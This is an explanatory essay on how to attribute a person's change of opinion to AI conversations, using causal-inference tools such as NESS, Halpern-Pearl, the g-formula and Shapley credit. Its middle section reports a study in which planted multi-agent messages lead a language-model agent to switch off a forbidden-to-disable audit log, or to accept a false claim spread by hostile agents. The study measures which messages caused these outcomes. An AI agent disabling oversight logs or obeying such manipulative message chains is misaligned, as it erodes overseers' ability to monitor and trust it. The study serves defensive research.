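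An investigator would make the same mistake by telling a language model to play "a resident who came to support the housing scheme". Because that prompt specifies the outcome, the simulated Marta would probably come to support the scheme whether or not she got the traffic figures, and the figures would appear to have made no difference.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing simulated users only by facts fixed before the conversation, or updating their state turn by turn from what has happened so far. For a replay of Marta's sixth week, this would rule out a profile based on her later messages.

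In Pearl's first step, the analyst uses Marta's final rating to infer something that existed before the reply, such as her susceptibility. The analyst then changes the reply and recalculates the rating. This is valid if the causal model is right. If the analyst instead treated the final rating itself as a fixed trait, the changed reply could not have its proper effect.

### Testing replay against real changes

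None of the simulation studies above compared the predicted difference between two replies in mid-conversation with the difference among real people who had received those replies at random. A test could use the design described earlier for randomizing Marta's traffic reply:

1. At a chosen moment in a conversation, each participant randomly gets one of two replies.
2. The simulator receives only what researchers knew about the person before that moment. It predicts the person's later belief under both replies.
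3. The researchers lock in these predictions before they see the outcomes. They then group people by the predicted effect and compare the two replies within each group.

Suppose the simulator predicts that one reply will raise support by 15 points more than the other for half of the participants and by 5 points more for the other half. If the real differences are 15 and 5, the simulator has identified a difference in susceptibility. If they are 10 in both halves, its average prediction is correct, but its predictions don't separate more susceptible participants from less susceptible ones. A test that compared only the overall averages would rate the simulator as fully accurate in both cases.

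The researchers should also compare the simulator with simpler methods, such as predicting the average effect for everyone or using only each person's first rating. Both the topic and the replies should be new, so that the simulator can't rely on published results.

The test would have to be large to detect realistic effects. If belief shifts vary about as much as they did in Shen and colleagues' conversations about everyday advice, a test with 2,000 people would estimate the difference between the two halves' effects with a margin of error of about 4 points, enough to distinguish an effect of 15 points from one of 5. Single replies probably have much smaller effects, and reducing the margin to 1 point would require about 30,000 people.

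Repeatedly randomizing replies to the same person could provide more direct evidence of their susceptibility. In the simple model, suppose someone's belief rises by an average of 22 points after messages of strength 10 and by 7 points after messages of strength zero. The difference of 15 points implies a susceptibility of 1.5. But this assumes that the person's susceptibility stays the same and, as before, that effects don't carry over from one reply to the next.

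Even a successful test would leave uncertainty about individuals, since the average effect within each group could still hide very different responses.

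## When several messages would each have been enough

Even a simulation that predicted Marta's reactions perfectly could mislead an investigator who removed one message at a time, because another message might have had the same effect. Suppose the assistant gives her the traffic figures in the sixth week and repeats them in the eighth, when she asks about parking. She stays undecided until the twelfth week, then thinks back over what she has read and decides to support the scheme. Either reply would have been enough to settle her worry about traffic, but if she had received neither, she would still oppose the scheme.

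The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. The sixth-week and eighth-week replies each fail the test because Marta would still have had the other. The probability of necessity is 0 for each reply and 1 for the two together. An investigator who checked the replies one by one would wrongly conclude that the figures had no influence on her.

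### The NESS test

Wright and Puppe (2016) discuss the same problem in *Causation*, using the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the but-for test, neither caused the damage.

Some defenders of the test describe the outcome in more detail. If the outcome is "Marta supports the scheme after reading the figures twice", both replies become necessary for it. Wright and Puppe object that this can make anything a cause. If the assistant also gave Marta a soup recipe, the recipe would be necessary for the outcome "Marta supports the scheme after reading the figures twice and reading a soup recipe".

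Another fix is to remove both replies at once. This gives the right answer for the pair. But removing both replies and the soup recipe would also leave Marta opposed, so we still need a rule that excludes the recipe.

The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré proposed a different test in 1959. Wright developed it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of that set would not have been enough on its own. Most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on the original, according to *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001).

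For Marta, one such set contains the sixth-week reply, her worry about traffic, her trust in the assistant and her lack of other serious objections. Without the reply, the rest of the set would not produce support, so the reply is a cause. The eighth-week reply is also a cause, because a second set has it in place of the sixth-week reply and would not produce support without it. The soup recipe is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it.

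The test also works when no single message is enough. If Marta needed two reassuring answers and got three, each answer is a cause, because it completes a sufficient pair with one of the others. Wright and Puppe disagree about messages that contribute unequally. Suppose Marta needed to hear about two studies, and one answer described two while another described a third. Wright would count the second answer as a cause by pairing it with the fact that the first described at least one study. Puppe would not, since the first answer was already enough.

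To apply the NESS test, we need to know which conditions were sufficient. We know a lot from physics and experience about what burns down a house, but we know of no law for working out which set of arguments is enough to change Marta's mind. Wright and Puppe acknowledge that it is often difficult to prove that one reason among many caused a decision.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In *Causes and Explanations* (2001, updated 2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causes that starts with equations describing how each event depends on others. For Marta's two replies, the equation is that she supports the scheme if she got the figures in the sixth week, the eighth week or both.

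Their definition keeps the but-for test but lets the analyst apply it in a changed situation. If the eighth-week reply had never come, Marta's support would have depended on the sixth-week reply, which makes the sixth-week reply a cause. By the same reasoning, the eighth-week reply is also a cause. Further conditions limit which changes the analyst may make.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a stricter rule. The analyst may hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. The eighth-week reply did come, so the analyst can't assume it was absent when testing the sixth-week reply. Only removing both replies changes the outcome, so the pair is the cause and each reply is part of it. A cause must also contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes the soup recipe.

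| Test | Each reply | The two replies together |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Necessary for her support |
| NESS | A cause | Contains two causes |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | A cause | Contains two causes |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | A cause |

The tests rely on the same facts but use different definitions of a cause. They become more useful when one event prevents another from having any effect. In an example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw still broke it. Halpern's rule counts her throw as a cause if the equations include whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

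Something similar could easily happen in a conversation, because messages arrive one after another. If the sixth-week reply had settled Marta's worry at once, the eighth-week reply would have had nothing left to settle, and only the sixth-week reply would be a cause. If she had skipped that reply and read only the eighth-week one, the later reply would be the cause. The assistant's messages could be identical in both cases. A rating from the seventh week might help distinguish the two cases, but most logs contain no ratings.

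The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the equations. Halpern shows that adding variables for how an outcome came about can turn part of a cause into a full cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) accepts that judgements about actual causes can be partly subjective, even though causation itself is not completely subjective.

### Scoring messages to an AI agent

All these tests require knowing what would have happened if various messages had been missing. When the recipient is an AI agent, we can rerun it without them.

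Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, uses a method called Collective Dependence Analysis. It is meant for cases where several agents exchange messages that look harmless separately but together lead an agent to break a rule. In one test task, agents share maintenance reports and then decide whether to turn off a system's audit log, which the rules forbid.

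The method first measures how strongly the model favours the forbidden action over the permitted one. It reads the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model and calculates:

support = log₂(probability of the forbidden action ÷ probability of the permitted action)

Support is 0 if the two are equally likely and 4 if the forbidden action is 16 times as likely. The method counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 4 as 4. Each message then gets two scores:

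necessity = support with all messages − support with all messages except this one

sufficiency = support with only this message − support with no messages

The agent's instructions stay in place throughout. The table shows idealized versions of the four main patterns, assuming support is 0 with no messages and 4 with all of them.

| Pattern | What the action requires | Necessity | Sufficiency | Smallest removal that stops it |
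|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A | A: 4 | A: 4 | A |
| Joint | A and B | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 0 | A or B |
| Redundant | A or B | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 4, B: 4 | A and B |
| Mixed | A, with B or C | A: 4, B: 0, C: 0 | A: 0, B: 0, C: 0 | A |

Redundant messages score 0 on necessity but high on sufficiency, so the sufficiency score can identify influence that the but-for test misses. In the mixed pattern, B and C each score 0 on both necessity and sufficiency, even though the action requires at least one of them. Detecting their role requires testing messages in combination.

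A conversation with 50 messages has more than a quadrillion possible combinations, so the method takes a shortcut:

1. One search starts with every message removed and puts each one back if support stays low. The messages still missing at the end form a group whose removal should stop the action.
2. A second search starts with no messages, adds them until support is high again, and then drops any it doesn't need.
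3. The method uses these searches and the individual scores to choose up to eight messages, and tests every combination of them.
4. It selects the smallest group whose removal eliminates at least 70% of the support that the messages had added.

For 50 messages, this took about 206 evaluations of the model on average. The method looks for combinations that closely match the definitions above. The smallest sets of messages that are enough for the action are the ones the NESS test uses, and the smallest sets whose removal prevents it are causes in Halpern's stricter sense.

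Support is capped at 4, which affects which messages are labelled "redundant". Suppose message A alone makes the forbidden action 16 times as likely as the permitted one, and A and B together make it 128 times as likely. Removing B would reduce the odds from 128 to 16, but B's necessity score would be 0 because support is 4 in both cases. "Redundant" therefore means that the remaining messages keep support high, even if the removed one had made the agent more certain.

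### What happened when the messages were gone

Chidichimo generated 2,520 conversations of 10, 30 or 50 messages, each containing planted messages that supported a forbidden action. In 1,670 of them, the model favoured the action and the messages had increased its support. To test the selected removals, Chidichimo ran the deciding agent 20 times with the full conversation and 20 times without the selected messages. The table also includes two tests on conversations not built around planted combinations.

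| Conversations | Violations or false answers with all messages | After removing the single most necessary message | After removing the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 with planted messages | 93% | 45% | 6% |
| 360 with a redundant pair | 99% | 81% | 7% |
| 360 with a redundant triple | 100% | 99% | 10% |
| 485 violations in agents' own conversations | 98% | 64% | 9% |
| 220 false beliefs | 58% | 50% | 2% |

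Removing the same number of messages at random left the violation rate in the first row at 88%, so shortening the conversation alone doesn't explain the fall to 6%. Removing one message worked fairly well overall because many of these conversations had a single or joint pattern, but it made almost no difference when three messages were interchangeable.

The fourth row shows that redundancy can arise without anyone planting it. Agents wrote their own messages in the audit-log task, and 61% of the qualifying violations were redundant. In those cases, the violation rate was still 93% after the most necessary message was removed. Across all 485 cases, removing the groups selected with the combination tests left a violation rate of 9%. Removing the same number of messages, ranked by the higher of their two scores, left a rate of 49%.

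### Removing a false belief

The last row of the table is closest to Marta's case because it concerns a belief. Agents used shared message boards to schedule a meeting, and hostile agents repeatedly claimed that one participant would be travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim and asked the same kind of agent again whether the participant was travelling. With the full conversation, 58% of answers were false. Removing the most necessary message reduced this only to 50%, but removing the selected group cut it to 2% and raised correct answers from 18% to 80%.

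The method classified 188 of the 220 cases as redundant. It removed an average of 8.2 messages from conversations that averaged 16.8, about half of each conversation. Removing that many messages is crude, since even removing the same number at random reduced false answers to 41%. Removing the messages with the highest individual scores reduced them to 4%, so testing combinations added little in this task once the number to remove was known.

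These agents had all originally given the false answer, but a rerun with nothing removed reproduced it only 58% of the time. One of the three models never repeated it in its seven cases. Chance affects each answer, and the companies providing the models may have run them with different settings. An investigator who removed a message, reran the agent once and saw the false answer disappear could therefore easily conclude that the removal caused a change that would have happened anyway.

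So rerunning an agent gives us only bounds on the probability of necessity, as with people. When a rerun ends in the false answer, the pooled figures give a probability of at least 0.97 that the answer depended on the selected group of messages. For the most necessary message alone, the probability is between 0.14 and 0.86.

### Stopping an action without fully explaining it

A removal can work even if the explanation is incomplete. In the mixed pattern, removing A stops the action, but a full explanation must also include B and C. On two tasks not used to set its thresholds, Chidichimo's method found an effective planted removal in 91% of mixed cases but identified exactly the right supporting messages in only 35%. It identified exactly the right messages in 65% of cases with redundant pairs, and in none of the four usable cases with three jointly necessary messages. Most conversations of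 that last kind did not qualify for analysis because their messages did not produce enough support for the forbidden action.

Chidichimo also tested every combination of messages in 225 of the ten-message conversations. In 52% of them, removing other minimal sets of messages, which included some outside the group the method had named, would also have stopped the action. Someone looking for a message to blame might therefore stop at the named group and miss the others.

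Copies were easier to miss in longer conversations. With 200 messages, the groups selected from redundant triples were incomplete, and removing those groups reduced violations only from 100% to 66%.

Repeating the analysis can also produce a different answer. In a test with recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to vote out hidden impostors, the method had to estimate support from ten sampled decisions. When Chidichimo reran the analysis on 40 votes, the method selected exactly the same messages to remove in 41% to 63% of the cases that qualified both times, depending on which runs were compared. The method also found removals that disrupted correct votes, so identifying the messages behind a decision doesn't show that they were misleading.

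These reruns measure something narrower than the message effect defined earlier, because they delete a message but leave later messages in place, including replies to it. If we deleted the assistant's sixth-week answer to Marta but kept her next message, "I hadn't seen those figures", the transcript would still show that she had received some reassuring figures. If the assistant had never sent them, she would have written something else.

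Chidichimo is the only author of this preprint and owns part of the company that employed him and funded the work. Other researchers can get the data and code only on request, and some of the logs are private. Redundancy plausibly explains the large differences between removing one message and removing a group, but the exact figures need independent confirmation.

### What changes when the recipient is a person

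Repetition can hide a message's contribution in people for the same logical reason, even in a randomized experiment. Suppose reading the traffic figures once raises a person's support by 10 points, and reading them again adds nothing. Researchers randomly decide whether the assistant includes the figures in its first answer about traffic. If 80% of the people whose first answer omits the figures read them in a later answer, the two groups' final ratings will differ by only 2 points on average. This is the correct effect of including the figures in the first answer, but it is only a fifth of the effect of reading them at all.

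Researchers could instead randomize whether the assistant ever gives the figures. To find out whether two particular replies are redundant, they could randomly assign people to get both, only the first, only the second, or neither. In this invented example, support is a yes-or-no answer:

| Replies with the figures | Share who support the scheme |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Only the first | 60% |
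| Only the second | 60% |
| Neither | 50% |

If neither reply ever makes anyone less likely to accept the belief, either one alone was enough for the 10% of people whom the figures persuaded, though the experiment can't show whether Marta is one of them. The number of groups needed also doubles with each message, so ten messages would require 1,024.

An AI agent can start every rerun from the same state, but Marta would remember the first conversation. A simulated Marta could start afresh each time, though the limitations described earlier would apply.

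The support score also has no equivalent for a person. Chidichimo could read small changes in a model's probabilities before it answered, but Marta can only give a rating.

It's also less clear whether repeated messages are redundant for people. Marta might forget the figures before she decides, so the eighth-week reply could be necessary as a reminder. She might trust the figures only after seeing them twice, so both replies would be necessary. Or the repetition might annoy her. The same two replies could combine differently for each reader.

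An investigator can still use the log to group messages that make the same point, and ask what Marta would have believed if the assistant had never given the figures. This avoids dismissing each reply because the other would have been enough, but it doesn't account for figures she saw outside the log. If she also read them in the local paper, her support might have been the same without the assistant's replies.

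## One person, several AI systems

Marta could have found the traffic figures in the local paper, but her search tool or companion app may also have given them to her, and the assistant's log would not record that.

Many people use more than one chatbot. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of American adults who ever use each of seven chatbots, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, and 49% of adults use any chatbot, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, so the average user uses about 2.4 of the seven. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds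 of task. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, only 17.6% used a single platform.

As Zou points out, a company's usage data doesn't cover what its customers do on other platforms. Joining the companies' logs would fill that gap, but the systems' effects would still be hard to separate because each system can change how Marta uses the others.

### How the influences tangle

Marta's changing opinion may affect which system she opens next. If the assistant makes her slightly more favourable to the scheme in the fourth week, she might then ask the companion app to help her imagine living there. Had she stayed doubtful, she might have used the search tool to look for objections. People do choose systems by task. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but had a 33% share of coding. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from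 several platforms, requests for information made up 34.2% of user requests to ChatGPT and 42.8% of those to Grok. Neither result shows whether people also switch systems to suit a new opinion.

Marta may also repeat to one system what another wrote. For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to keep a diary of their AI use for four days. One participant pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT and asked for its opinion, to start a debate between the two. Another asked Gemini for evidence to support an answer from ChatGPT, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT to check it. The researchers had recruited people who already combined several systems, so the study doesn't show how common this is. If Marta did the same, the search tool's log would contain the assistant's argument under her name. An analyst with only that log would conclude that the argument was her own,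 and might count the search tool's agreement as flattery.

Different systems can also give her the same information because they draw on the same sources or the same underlying model. If the assistant and the search tool both summarize the council's traffic report, their answers are probably redundant, and an error in the report could mislead her through both.

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

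A similar result for forecasts is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a "single oracle with noise". But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two models picked unrelated random numbers between 0.3 and 0.7, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

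If Marta treats the systems' answers as independent, their agreement might persuade her more than any single answer would. In an experiment with 94 people, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that discussing a social topic with several AI agents changed opinions more than discussing it with one, though five agents had no more effect than three. Those participants talked to the agents as a group, but Marta uses separate apps and would have to notice the agreement herself.

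Finally, an assistant can use stored memories of a person in later sessions, and people can now move those memories between companies. In March 2026, Google introduced tools that import a person's memories and chat history from other assistants into Gemini (Shrivastava, 2026, *Gemini now lets you import memory, chats from ChatGPT, Claude*). Anthropic offers a similar tool for Claude. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* (2026) reproduces the prompt that users paste into ChatGPT to request everything it has stored about them, including personal details, goals and recurring topics. If ChatGPT had recorded that Marta "supports the housing scheme", Claude could start from that description before she mentioned housing to it.

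TechCabal also notes that ChatGPT's downloadable archive contains a person's conversations but not its stored memory in a clean, transferable form. An investigator with Marta's archives from all three companies might therefore have every conversation but not everything that influenced the replies.

### When an earlier effect steers later exposure

Time-varying confounding arises when an earlier exposure changes something that then influences both later exposure and the final outcome. A standard medical example is the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, in people with HIV. As *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, the count predicts who will receive the drug zidovudine and who will survive, and earlier doses of zidovudine change the count.

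Marta's support for the scheme halfway through the three months is the equivalent of the CD4 count. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes the general case, in which an earlier value of the outcome can both carry the effect of one exposure and confound the effect of the next.

Imagine 2,000 residents of her town. Half of them, chosen by coin toss, get the assistant (A) for the first six weeks. Everyone then states whether they support the scheme, and this interim support is recorded as L = 1 for yes and L = 0 for no. For the next six weeks, people decide for themselves whether to use the search tool (B), and at the end they state their view again. All the numbers are invented.

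| Had the assistant | Interim view | Residents | Used the search tool | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Support | 600 | 480, of whom 384 end as supporters | 120, of whom 84 do |
| Yes | Oppose | 400 | 80, of whom 24 do | 320, of whom 64 do |
| No | Support | 400 | 320, of whom 256 do | 80, of whom 56 do |
| No | Oppose | 600 | 120, of whom 36 do | 480, of whom 96 do |

The assistant raises interim support from 40% to 60%. Of the interim supporters, 80% use the search tool, compared with 20% of interim opponents. In both groups, people who use the tool are 10 percentage points more likely to end as supporters (80% against 70% among interim supporters, and 30% against 20% among interim opponents). The example assumes that nothing other than interim view affects both the choice to use the tool and final support, so the tool's true effect is 10 points.

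A simple comparison of users and non-users greatly overstates the search tool's effect. Of the 1,000 users, 700 end as supporters, compared with 300 of the 1,000 non-users, but most of this 40-percentage-point difference existed before anyone opened the tool.

Comparing only people with the same interim view corrects the search tool's estimated effect to 10 points but wrongly puts the assistant's effect at zero. Among interim supporters who used the search tool, for example, 80% end as supporters whether or not they had the assistant. The assistant worked by turning opponents into interim supporters, and this comparison removes that effect.

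*A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (2013) describes the same dilemma in election campaigns. Candidates adjust their advertising in response to polls that their earlier advertising has already affected. Estimates of the advertising's effect are confounded if the analyst ignores the polls, but controlling for the polls removes part of the effect of the earlier ads.

Holding interim support fixed can even make a system that raises support appear to lower it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that this kind of adjustment can create new confounding, called collider bias. Suppose some residents dislike all new building and nobody recorded this. They probably make up a larger share of the people who still oppose the scheme after six weeks with a persuasive assistant than of the opponents who never had the assistant. If we compare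 these two groups, the one with the assistant may therefore end up less supportive.

### Robins's g-formula

James Robins, a biostatistician, published a solution in 1986, the g-formula. For two exposures and one interim variable, it is:

E[Y(a,b)] = sum over l of E[Y | a, l, b] × P(l | a)

Y(a,b) is the final view a person would have if we set their use of the assistant to a and their use of the search tool to b, with 1 for use and 0 for no use. E is the average, which here is the share who support the scheme. P(l | a) is the share of people with assistant use a who held interim view l.

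To find the support we would see if everyone used both systems:

1. Take the people who had the assistant. After six weeks, 60% support the scheme and 40% oppose it.
2. Find how people in each group end up when they also use the search tool: 80% of the interim supporters and 30% of the interim opponents support the scheme.
3. Weight these results by the shares from the first step: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

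The other three combinations work the same way.

| | No search tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 |
| Assistant | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 |

Each system raises support by 10 points, whether or not people use the other. The formula estimates the search tool's effect by comparing people with the same interim view, but it also accounts for the assistant's effect on how many people hold each view.

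The assistant's effect is 10 points if we hold use of the search tool fixed. If people choose whether to use the search tool, 556 of the 1,000 with the assistant end as supporters, compared with 444 of the 1,000 without it, a difference of 11.2 points. The extra 1.2 points arise because the assistant creates more interim supporters, who are more likely to use the search tool. As a result, 56% of people with the assistant use the search tool, compared with 44% of those without it. Someone deciding whether to withdraw the assistant would want the larger figure, since it includes the change in how people use other systems.

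In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) show that the wrong method can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. They invented a cohort of 15,000 people and specified what would happen to each group under every combination of two exposures, so they knew the true effects. The table shows the risk of the outcome.

| Method | Neither exposure | Both exposures | Apparent effect |
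|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the interim variable | 39% | 51% | +12 points |
| Treating it as fixed from the start | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| g-formula, which gives the correct answer | 66% | 48% | −18 points |

The formula assumes sequential exchangeability, which means that the first exposure is as good as random, and the second is as good as random among people with the same first exposure and the same interim variable. In the imaginary town, a coin toss guarantees the first part and the invented numbers guarantee the second. In Marta's town, the second part would fail if a persuasive neighbour both sent people to the search tool and made them support the scheme. *gfoRmula* (2019), a guide to software for these calculations, says that researchers cannot test whether they have measured enough of the relevant variables.

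Three months of ordinary use also involve far more than two decisions. Recording only whether Marta used each of her three systems in each of 12 weeks gives about 69 billion possible patterns. Analysts therefore have to model how belief and use change from week to week instead of counting people in each group, and the answer depends on whether the model is right. The result is still an average over a population. If everyone in the imaginary town used both systems, the bounds for one person described earlier show that the probability that a given supporter would not be one without the search tool could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83.

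### Three companies with three logs

The company that runs the search tool has records of its 1,000 users but not of the non-users. Suppose it asks users for their opinion when they first mention the scheme and again at the end, and support falls from 80% to 70%. Without the tool, only 60% of these users would have ended as supporters. The tool's causal effect is therefore a 10-point rise in support, although the belief shift is a 10-point fall, which makes the tool seem to have put people off.

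If the assistant's company randomly assigned people to the two groups itself and can survey both, it can estimate the full effect of 11.2 points without seeing anyone else's log. Without random assignment, it knows only that 55.6% of its users ended up as supporters.

Now suppose the companies join their logs, so an analyst can see who used which system and where everyone ended up, but nobody recorded interim support. The analyst compares people with the same use of the assistant:

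| | Used the search tool | Did not use it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant | 72.9% | 33.6% | 39 points |
| Did not have it | 66.4% | 27.1% | 39 points |

The estimated effect of the search tool is still 39 points, hardly better than the 40 from the simple comparison. Holding use of the search tool fixed also distorts the estimated effect of the assistant, which shrinks to 6.5 points even though a coin toss decided who had the assistant. Joining the logs added information about exposure, but the confounding came from a belief that the logs didn't record.

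An analyst might try to infer the missing interim belief from what people typed. If this misclassified a random 10% of residents, the g-formula estimate of the search tool's effect would be about 24 points, more than twice the true figure. The error rate may be higher than 10% for opinions that people never state directly, since human raters agree only moderately about whether a message endorses a delusion.

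### Dividing the credit

Advertisers often have to divide the credit for a sale between several ads. One simple method, the last-touch rule, gives all the credit to the last ad before the purchase. In Marta's case, it would credit the last system she used before she expressed support for the scheme. If she had already made up her mind and then opened the search tool to find the date of the council meeting, the search tool would get the credit for her decision.

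The Shapley value, a more careful rule from game theory, credits each system with the average increase in support from adding it, taken over every order in which the systems could be added. Suppose 40% of people would support the scheme with neither system and 60% with either or both. The assistant adds 20 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its credit is 10 points. The search tool also gets 10 points, even though removing either system alone would change nothing.

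The same credit can also result from quite different causal effects:

| Pattern | Neither | Assistant only | Search tool only | Both | Shapley credit for each | Fall in support if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Either is enough | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10 points | 0 |
| Both are needed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 10 points | 20 points |

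The Shapley value meets reasonable requirements for a fair division. The shares add up to the total gain, systems that contribute equally get equal credit, and a system that never adds anything gets none. *CausalMTA* (2022), a method for crediting ads, uses the Shapley value partly for its fairness. But a fair division of the gain doesn't tell us what would have happened without one of the systems. A court asking whether Marta would support the scheme without the assistant needs the last column of the table, and the Shapley value is the same in all three rows.

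The rule also needs a support figure for every combination of systems, and these figures are causal estimates. If they come from a confounded log, the credit will be just as confounded. *CausalMTA* therefore tries to remove confounding between users in a separate step before calculating the credit.

Some versions discard even more information. *DCRMTA* (2024) deletes ads from a recorded sequence, predicts the chance of a purchase each time, and calculates Shapley values from the predictions. It then sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. Under that rule, a companion app that turned people against the scheme would get zero credit, the same as one that had no effect. In each row of the table above, each system would get half the credit. This could suggest that the two systems produced all the support, although two thirds of the supporters would have supported the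 scheme anyway. Deleting the assistant from Marta's record would also ignore the possibility that she would not have opened the search tool without it.

### Withholding systems in combination

A factorial experiment would estimate the missing support figures directly. It would use the four-group design described earlier for the two traffic replies, with the assistant and the search tool in place of the replies. The researchers would assign the search tool at random, so people's interim opinions could no longer affect who had it. They could then compare final support in the four groups without measuring L.

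The experiment would also distinguish the three patterns in the credit table. The researchers would calculate the interaction:

interaction = support with both − support with assistant only − support with search tool only + support with neither

Suppose using two AI systems raises a person's support for a policy by 20 points. The interaction is the difference between this joint effect and the sum of the effects each system has alone. It is 0 if the effects add, −20 points if either system alone is enough to produce the full effect, and +20 points if both are needed. Interactions are harder to estimate than single effects. With 2,000 people and support near 50%, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points for the average effect of one system but 8.8 points for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 4.4 points would take 8,000 people.

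Keeping people away from a system is harder, because someone without the assistant can open another chatbot in seconds. The experiment would then compare the assistant with its replacement. This comparison may be right for judging what would happen if one company withdrew its product, but it would understate the effect of the assistant's answers compared with using no AI at all. Taking away a companion app could also distress people who depend on it. Researchers could instead ask the companies to switch off discussion of the scheme for some users, though refusing to discuss it might itself influence what those users think.

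### Randomizing repeatedly within one person

A factorial experiment estimates average effects across people. To learn more about Marta herself, researchers could randomize her exposure many times. Health researchers call this a micro-randomized trial, and they can randomize each participant hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015). *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) reports that in Sense2Stop, a trial aimed at helping people stop smoking, researchers randomized participants every minute for ten days.

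A single app could give Marta access to all three systems. Whenever she asked about the scheme, the app would choose one at random, and she would rate her support the next day. This design randomizes the system, while the earlier design for single messages randomizes the reply at one turn. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides methods for trials with more than two options and a yes-or-no outcome.

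Because the app chooses at random each time, Marta's current belief cannot affect which system she gets. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) points out that this kind of trial guarantees sequential ignorability and positivity, two of the conditions described earlier for single messages. Her belief could still affect how often she asks and what she asks about, so the result would apply only to the occasions when she asked.

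This design suits beliefs less well than the behaviour it was made for. In a trial called HeartSteps, a phone suggested physical activity and researchers looked at whether people walked within the next hour. But an argument that Marta accepts on Monday may still affect her rating on Friday, after she has used two other systems. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) advises against measuring the outcome over a period so long that the effect has decayed, or so short that it may not have appeared yet. If the assistant's argument persuades Marta only after she has thought about it for a week, researchers using next-day ratings will miss its effect or attribute it to another system.

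Exposures overlapped in Sense2Stop. The outcome was whether a person had an episode of stress within 120 minutes of each randomization, and the phone could randomize again many times in that window. The researchers therefore have to specify what happens in the rest of the window. They might compare a message now with no message for two hours, or with no message now but a chance of one a few minutes later, and these comparisons estimate different effects. For Marta, the effect of getting the assistant on Monday likewise depends on what she uses on Tuesday.

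Even with no carry-over, data from one person give imprecise estimates. Suppose Marta uses each system 20 times and her rating changes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimated difference between two systems would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A system that moved her by 2 points per conversation could have a large effect over three months and remain undetected. Pooling many participants makes the average effect more precise, but that average may not apply to Marta.

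*Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) proposes methods for both situations. With many comparable people, it reweights them according to how likely each exposure was given their history. With only one person, it uses a model of how the effect develops over time in place of a comparison with other people, so a wrong assumption about how quickly Marta's beliefs fade would make the estimate wrong.

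### Belief ratings on a schedule

Asking people for their opinion on fixed dates is a much easier improvement. In the imaginary town, adding one accurate rating at six weeks changes the search tool's estimated effect from 39 points to the correct 10.

The dates of the ratings should not depend on when someone opens a chatbot. If the search tool asked for a rating only at the start of each session, it would collect ratings mostly from people who were already interested, and none from people who never used it. The ratings also have to come after the earlier exposure and before the later choice. If Marta rates the scheme on Sunday, her neighbour persuades her on Tuesday, and she opens the search tool on Wednesday, Sunday's rating won't reflect the change of mind that led her to open it. More frequent ratings would help, although answering the same question repeatedly can influence the answers.

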